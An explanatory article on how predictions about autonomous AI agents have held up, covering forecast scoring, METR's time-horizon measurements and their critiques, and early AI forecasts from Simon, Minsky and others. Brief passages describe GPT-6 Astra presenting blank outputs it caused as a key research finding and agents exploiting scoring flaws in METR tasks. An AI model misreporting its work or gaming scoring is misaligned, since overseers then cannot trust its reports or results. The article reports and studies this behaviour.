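# How Well Past Predictions About Autonomous AI Agents Have Held Up

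## What an agent prediction is and how to score one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, with little human direction. People have been predicting since the 1950s when machines would carry out long pieces of work in this way. These predictions have come from researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters, as well as from critics who expected much less. Many are hard to score because they leave open what would count as success, so two careful readers can disagree about whether the same prediction came true.

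### Agents and programs that answer questions

The word "agent" used to have a much broader meaning than it does now. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, includes anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat qualifies, so by this definition agents existed long before anyone predicted them. Researchers who work with language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, use the word more narrowly. Many of them also treat it as a matter of degree, and call a system more "agentic" if it can handle a more complex environment or needs less instruction on how to reach its goal.

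If a traveller asks a question-answering program which trains run to Lyon on Friday, it returns text, and the traveller still has to compare fares and book. An agent told to "get me to Lyon by Friday for under 80 euros" searches, compares fares, fills in the booking form, detects that the payment failed and tries another card. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a loop around a language model, in which the system observes, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory and checks the outcome, then repeats. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent, but the surrounding tools and code differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and code scaffolding.

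Good answers to single questions are weak evidence that a system can do a long job, because errors accumulate over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, finishes a hundred-step job without error only about 37% of the time.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call existing definitions of an agent "nebulous" and decline to add another. To be included, a product had to do most of its tasks independently, though it could turn to the user for critical decisions. It also had to pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer instead of merely conversing, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. This is a low bar, since three tool calls may take a few seconds while an employee's project takes weeks. Agents that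 meet it plainly exist, and the current disagreements are about how much they can do, how well, and for whom.

### Tests, real work and adoption

A prediction about agents may be about any of three things: benchmark scores, performance in real work, or adoption. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Performance in real work means whether an employer or client would accept the result. Adoption means how many firms and households use agents, and how heavily.

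These can move at very different speeds. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar division between AI methods, applications and adoption. It uses electricity as a historical example. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics, and the gains came only after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines. Whether AI will take as long is disputed, but a forecaster in 1890 could have correctly predicted how dynamos would improve and still been wrong about how soon factories would benefit from them.

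"Agents will handle office work by 2027" is an invented but typical prediction. As of early December 2026, whether it scores as right or wrong depends almost entirely on the target, meaning what counts as handling office work.

Judged by test scores, the prediction looks correct. OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes per task. If the prediction had set a threshold of 70%, it would have come true.

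Tests on real work have had the opposite result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The researchers graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the rubric items on average, and the researchers commented that "a 65% score is still a failed task". In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models under study. However, the researchers had dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably, usually at the first try. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,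 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that hold the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Whether a prediction about adoption came true also depends on the threshold. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from June and July 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. If experimenting counts as handling office work, the prediction came true two years early, but hardly anyone would accept that reading. Counting users instead of experiments only partly solves the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but those adults' use that month came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

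Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores doesn't imply accuracy in predicting adoption, or the reverse, and forecasters don't always overestimate adoption. In at least one careful record, a forecaster who registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025 reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the benchmark predictions had been somewhat too high and the predictions of AI companies' revenue much too low. Revenue is a measure of adoption because it comes from paying customers.

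### What makes a prediction gradable

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He mainly found that he could not determine this from past forecasting exercises. His reasons imply that a better prediction needs a date, a threshold, a source that will settle the outcome, and a probability.

Some old forecasts have a usable date and threshold. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by the year 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for the same year has no clear threshold. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only passes IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. "Handle office work" is unclear in the same way. The date in the invented sentence is also loose, since "by 2027" may mean by the first day of that year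 or the last.

Resolution means deciding, by rules set in advance, whether a prediction came true. It requires a source that will still exist and still measure the right thing when the prediction is checked. Even a precise forecast can be hard to resolve without one. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources with figures for some years but not for 2000, so they had to guess.

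The choice of source can change whether a prediction about agents counts as correct. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark built from real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its headline figure is the share of projects in which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that human judges passed 8.3% of the projects by the model Claude Opus 4.8, while an automated judge, tuned to agree with people on earlier models, passed 18.8%. A prediction of "at least 15%" would therefore have been correct only under the automated judge. The human judgment is the better one here, because checking a 3D model or an animation requires opening and inspecting it in professional software, a kind of computer work that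 agents still did badly.

A gradable version of the invented sentence might read: "By 31 December 2027 the Remote Labor Index will list an agent that human judges pass on at least half the projects; probability 40%." This version can be settled, but it is no longer about office work, because the index consists of freelance commissions that arrive with a written brief. Narayanan and Kapoor object strongly to this kind of substitution. Their example is a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such an exam result would not even show whether AI can replace professional workers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a milder version of the point about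 the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. It argues that progress on them should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a whole profession can be automated.

The objection is a good one, but it does not justify the vague sentence, because nobody can show that sentence to be wrong. A forecaster who cares about the broad claim can pair it with several narrow questions, each with a different target, and accept the result of each.

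Even when the outcomes are known, a success rate depends on the grading rules. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial hit earns half a point.

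### Calibration, the Brier score and the pace ratio

A success rate means little without stated probabilities. Muehlhauser notes that if half of someone's predictions come true, we should judge that person very differently depending on whether their stated confidence was 50% or 90%. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of twenty events is well calibrated if about fourteen of them occur. But calibration alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can do it by predicting coin flips at 50%.

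The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who gives 50% to every event scores 0.25 each time.

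Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.30. If she says 50%, it is 0.25. Any forecast other than 70% gives her a worse expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

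Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Sports and weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier. The solution is to compare each score with a baseline, which is the score a method that requires no judgment would get on the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave his experts questions with fixed answer options so that he could compare them with a "dart-throwing chimp" choosing at random. Predictions about agents can usually be compared with a tougher baseline, which assumes that the recent trend continues.

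Some predictions describe a path instead of a single event. For these, a more useful measure is the pace ratio, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. If a forecaster expects a score to climb from 20 to 60 in a year and it reaches 50, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded its own scenario. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the expected 13, so the ratio was about 0.19.

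A pace ratio is easy to convert into a delay. At a steady ratio of 0.65, an event predicted to happen in two years takes about three. But the ratio can only be calculated for a quantity with a starting value, and it doesn't account for any uncertainty the forecaster expressed. An average of several ratios also depends on how they are weighted. The AI Futures Project put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace when it averaged over categories, and at 75% when it averaged over individual predictions, nearly half of which concerned computing power.

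### What a miss can and cannot show

A missed deadline shows only that the event did not happen in time. It may happen a month later or never. When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Less than a year later, the best agent completed 15.8%. A forecast of 15% within three months would have been wrong, but the miss would not have proved that agents could not do such work.

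To tell whether a missed prediction is late or will never come true, we need other evidence, chiefly whether the measured quantity is moving. A pace ratio of 0.6 points to lateness, while one near zero over several years suggests an obstacle, though not necessarily a permanent one. Sceptics' predictions need a deadline as much as enthusiasts' do before anyone can score them. If agents succeed at a task, that refutes "agents will never do this" and confirms "agents will do this one day", but continued failure can't settle either claim. If agents still haven't done the task by 2030, a sceptic who said "not before 2030" deserves credit on the same terms as an enthusiast who said "by 2030" deserves blame.

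Probabilities make it harder still to fault a forecaster for one failed prediction, since someone who gives events a 70% chance expects three in ten not to happen. Suppose a rival gave the same event 30%, and it doesn't happen. That outcome was more likely on the rival's number by 7 to 3, so an observer who began with no preference between the two numbers should now put 70% on the rival's being nearer the truth. This is some evidence against the first forecaster, but hardly a refutation. Even ten predictions are few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% each time will see five or fewer come true in about 15% of such sets. With a hundred predictions, bad luck alone would almost never produce a result of half or fewer, provided the events are independent. Predictions about agents seldom are. If models improve faster than expected, twenty predictions may fail for the same reason,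 and they should then count as far fewer than twenty. A single failure does count heavily against an extremely confident forecast. Someone who gave 99% to an event that didn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

### The kinds of evidence

The surviving evidence meets these standards unevenly. Archives and collections of old predictions go back furthest but seldom include probabilities. Surveys of AI researchers give dates and usually probabilities. Scored contests come closest to the full specification but are recent; Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one. The pace ratio suits year-by-year scenarios and extrapolated trends, including trends in the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can finish. Company leaders and their critics have made many public predictions, often loosely worded. Trials and workplace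 records show how much help people expected from agents and how much they got.

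## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

A pace ratio needs a quantity with a starting value, and for agents the best-known one is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Although easy to misread, a time horizon is much easier to picture than an ordinary benchmark score, because it is given in minutes or hours of human work rather than as a percentage of tasks that few readers have seen.

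### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR begins with a set of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228: 66 very short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine-learning research problems. Most concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Each must also be a single, connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page tracking the measurements, describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

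METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The "human time" of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours. METR often can't calculate this, because nobody attempts a task or too few people succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR had to use an expert's estimate instead for 29% of tasks.

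Next, the agent attempts every task, typically six to eight times. Reviewers check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The parameters h and β describe the agent, and METR picks the values that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

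The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.8, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. The curve also gives this agent an 88% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 36% chance of finishing a 24-hour one. Taken literally, the curve puts the agent's 99% horizon at a little over two minutes. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort them.

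Two numbers determine the whole fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not really a second measurement. Kwa (2026) points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that an agent that improves only on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run only on the rest. This helps someone deciding what to delegate, because a few trial runs on one kind of task would show whether the agent can do it.

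### The record since 2019

METR has published three versions of the measurements. Time Horizon 1.0 came with the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.1 followed in January 2026 with more tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks in November 2026.

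The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR computed them. Most of the figures with intervals come from METR's January 2026 release note. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR. The GPT-6 Astra figure is approximate and comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information.

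| Model | Released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) | – |
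| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | 12 h (5.3–66) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | – | – | about a work week |

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or about one every six months. But the rate depends on which years and tasks go into the fit, and METR's published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two.

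| Task set | Models included in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months, in METR's rounding) |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2023 onwards | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 onwards | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 onwards | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 update | recent frontier models | 3.6 months |

Only part of the fall in doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 reflects faster progress. On the original tasks, starting the fit in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. The remaining drop, to 131 days, came from changing the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones,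 because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original paper's figure was seven.

The table allows a rough check of the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports from the November update. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon ten months later was seven to eight times as long, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. The two horizons come from different task sets, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the 3.6-month figure is at least plausible.

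Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on the doubling time. Task horizons grow by a factor of about 3.3 in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

To measure an agent, METR needs both tasks the agent can finish and tasks it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that agents would fail. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's abilities stopped. METR's David Rein wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

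Only 31 of the 228 tasks had a human completion time of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. This explains why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, with an upper end more than twelve times its lower end. For these reasons, Cotra does not take the twelve-hour figure literally. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

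With so little data at the top of the range, small choices in the analysis change the results. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which METR's Alexander Barry explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong agents, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and took Claude Opus 4.6 from about fourteen and a half hours to just under twelve.

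Barry then looked for other choices that might matter as much. The strangest result came from changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was no worse on any task. The real agent occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by falling more gently, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. The 80% horizon rose, as expected, almost doubling to over two hours.

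Barry also tried other curve shapes, and the 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable ones. Dropping the tasks that METR had made public cut the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which rewards a kind of optimisation work that the model is good at in general. Having seen the answers in training could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign of memorised material.

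By that explanation the model did not cheat, but the explanation supports a different complaint. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post by shash42, points out that only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that determined a leading model's score. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and AI companies train heavily on both. This training could raise a model's score even if the company wasn't aiming to do well on METR's chart, because one or two extra successes in that range lengthened the horizon noticeably. The chart may therefore show faster progress than a broader sample of software work would.

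Most of Barry's alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but nearly all stayed inside the published intervals. In spring 2026, "12 hours" could fairly be read as "probably between 5 and 20 hours". Even 5 hours is far longer than GPT-4's few minutes, so the uncertainty casts little doubt on the claim that horizons grew enormously. But it makes it very hard to rank two models with similar horizons or to measure the pace of growth over a few months.

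### How well human time measures difficulty

The human times are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Allowing for this might reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

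METR may also be making an error in the opposite direction, because it averages only the successful attempts. If someone struggles for six hours and gives up, those hours aren't counted in the human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. When the same analysis allowed for a systematic error as large as the typical gap between two people, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 either way.

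The doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's wouldn't change. Only a percentage error that varies with task length can change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. Their faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so growth would look slower than it was.

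Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They used item-response theory, a method common in school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated 26 AI models as the pupils and METR's 228 tasks as the questions, then compared each task's estimated difficulty with the time it takes a human.

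Over the whole range, the length of a task correlates well with its difficulty for AI. But between 2 and 30 minutes the correlation nearly disappears, and a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did, by the Brier score and several similar measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the two curves were almost the same for the strongest models.

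This flaw in the measure is real but limited. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates directly, without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So the chart has been a good index of general ability on these tasks, even where the label "minutes of human work" was misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their worry about the future seems right, because nothing guarantees that tasks lasting weeks will get harder at the same steady rate as tasks lasting hours. If difficulty levels off again among longer tasks, progress will look sudden.

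Critics have argued both that the horizons are too long and that they are too short. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that the 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss holds that METR's figures describe only a task of typical difficulty for its length. A factor of ten looks too large, because Nguyen and Fithian's main model averages over that variation and its curve for the strongest agents nearly matched METR's. Barry's alternative curves also mostly raised the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss adds that even a tenfold error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it would affect every model's horizon alike.

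People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. It finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Comparing agents with people is reasonable, but this horizon is the point where their reliability curves cross. Both curves slope gently, so a small change in either slope can move that point a long way, and the 1.9-month estimate therefore deserves less trust than METR's own figures.

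*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method outside METR's tasks, to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need, and both ranked the models in much the same order. The paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model, since they depend on the choice of people and problems.

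### The judgement tasks of November 2026

METR's tasks up to this point had clear goals and results that a program could check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct results, and that training has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Training this way is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A long horizon on checkable tasks might therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

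The November update added more open-ended tasks to test this directly. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, models designed new evaluations of AI systems in one task, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models that had finished a week of well-specified work fell short on assignments that METR's staff handle routinely.

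Performance on the design task has nevertheless been improving. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is low. There is no estimate yet of a doubling time for judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and part of the reason is probably that an expert has to read and grade the work for every data point.

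### What a time horizon does not mean

A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for twelve hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and METR does not use the agents' running time in the calculation.

METR's human testers have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a working day.

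A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not apply. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend it to understanding video, where the time a task took humans was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. Even within software, agents succeed less often on messy tasks. Their success rate also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, because a colleague may refuse to merge code that passes every test.

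Finally, an agent with a given 50% horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. Whether that is good enough depends on how hard it is to check the agent's work and start again. It may be acceptable for a program with reliable tests. For a legal filing or a change to a live database, the 80% horizon is more relevant, though failing one time in five is still too often. In the March 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold, with horizons of twelve hours at 50% and roughly an hour and ten minutes at 80%.

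## Archives: expert systems, robot vehicles and software agents, 1957 to 2007

METR could measure GPT-2 six years after its release because the model still runs. Nobody can test most twentieth-century machines this way, so the evidence for that period comes from talks, plans and magazine articles of the time, and from what historians later found.

### The first ten-year and twenty-year predictions

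The best-known early forecasts come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Allen Newell had recently helped write a program that proved mathematical theorems. They made four predictions with a ten-year deadline, which are reprinted in the blog post *1957* (Conversable Economist, 2020). The table adds a later prediction by Simon and one by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. Muehlhauser (2016) read both in their original context for a study of old AI forecasts.

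| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Same talk | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; 1996 at the earliest |
| Same talk | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Impossible to score |
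| Same talk | Most theories in psychology "will take the form of computer programs" or of statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed; still untrue in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1997 | Missed |

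The music prediction can't be scored because Simon didn't specify which critics would judge the music or what standard it had to meet. He mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois already composed music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting, so a lenient referee could have counted the prediction as true on the day he made it.

Simon and Newell's chess prediction is the easiest to judge. They allowed ten years, and it took forty. The date their theorem prediction came true depends on whether the computer had to discover the theorem or only prove it. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem.

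Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if it had a numerical goal and a known method of solution. Drafting a sick-leave policy is an ill-structured problem, and they believed that most important decisions in organisations were of this kind. They claimed that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. Their evidence was a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played checkers fairly well, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and their own theorem-prover. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". They were also the wrong examples for the claim, because a proof or a game of checkers, unlike a sick-leave policy, has a clear goal and a result that anyone can check.

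Writers usually date Simon's twenty-year prediction to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The prediction is also milder in context. Simon was discussing which jobs would be worth automating, and he expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. That expectation has held up well, but his claim about what machines would be technically capable of was wrong on any reading.

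In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, with a margin of error of a factor of one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-made science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine smarter than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. That is a harder target than a useful brain, but his central date had still moved about 15 years later in the 11 years since his first forecast.

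Not everyone at the time was so hopeful. When Minsky offered some bets about the future of computers at a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked a good question but made no forecast. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected "remarkable advances" over ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the approach that Simon and Newell favoured. Shannon expected little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells over the same period, unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. The forecast about nerve networks was right, since they had few practical successes before the late 1980s. The one about heuristic programming was at least defensible, given the expert systems of the early 1980s.

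### The disputed quotation of 1970

The boldest quotation of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. If Minsky did say this, he was wrong, because nothing close to such a machine existed by 1978, the end of the range he gave.

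Minsky denied the quotation as soon as the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never happened. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to *Historical Perspective*, a National Academies history of robot perception, Shakey needed about an hour for each move of a few metres, on an indoor floor with a few simple blocks.

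The quotation shouldn't count as a failed prediction by Minsky, although none of this proves that his memory was accurate. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and would have preferred 15 years, and Minsky's own sentence of 1967 was ambitious.

### How an expert system works

By the end of the 1970s, many researchers had turned from general problem-solvers to expert systems, programs that could do one specialist's job. An expert system has a set of if-then rules, which programmers write with the help of specialists, and an inference program that applies the rules to a case.

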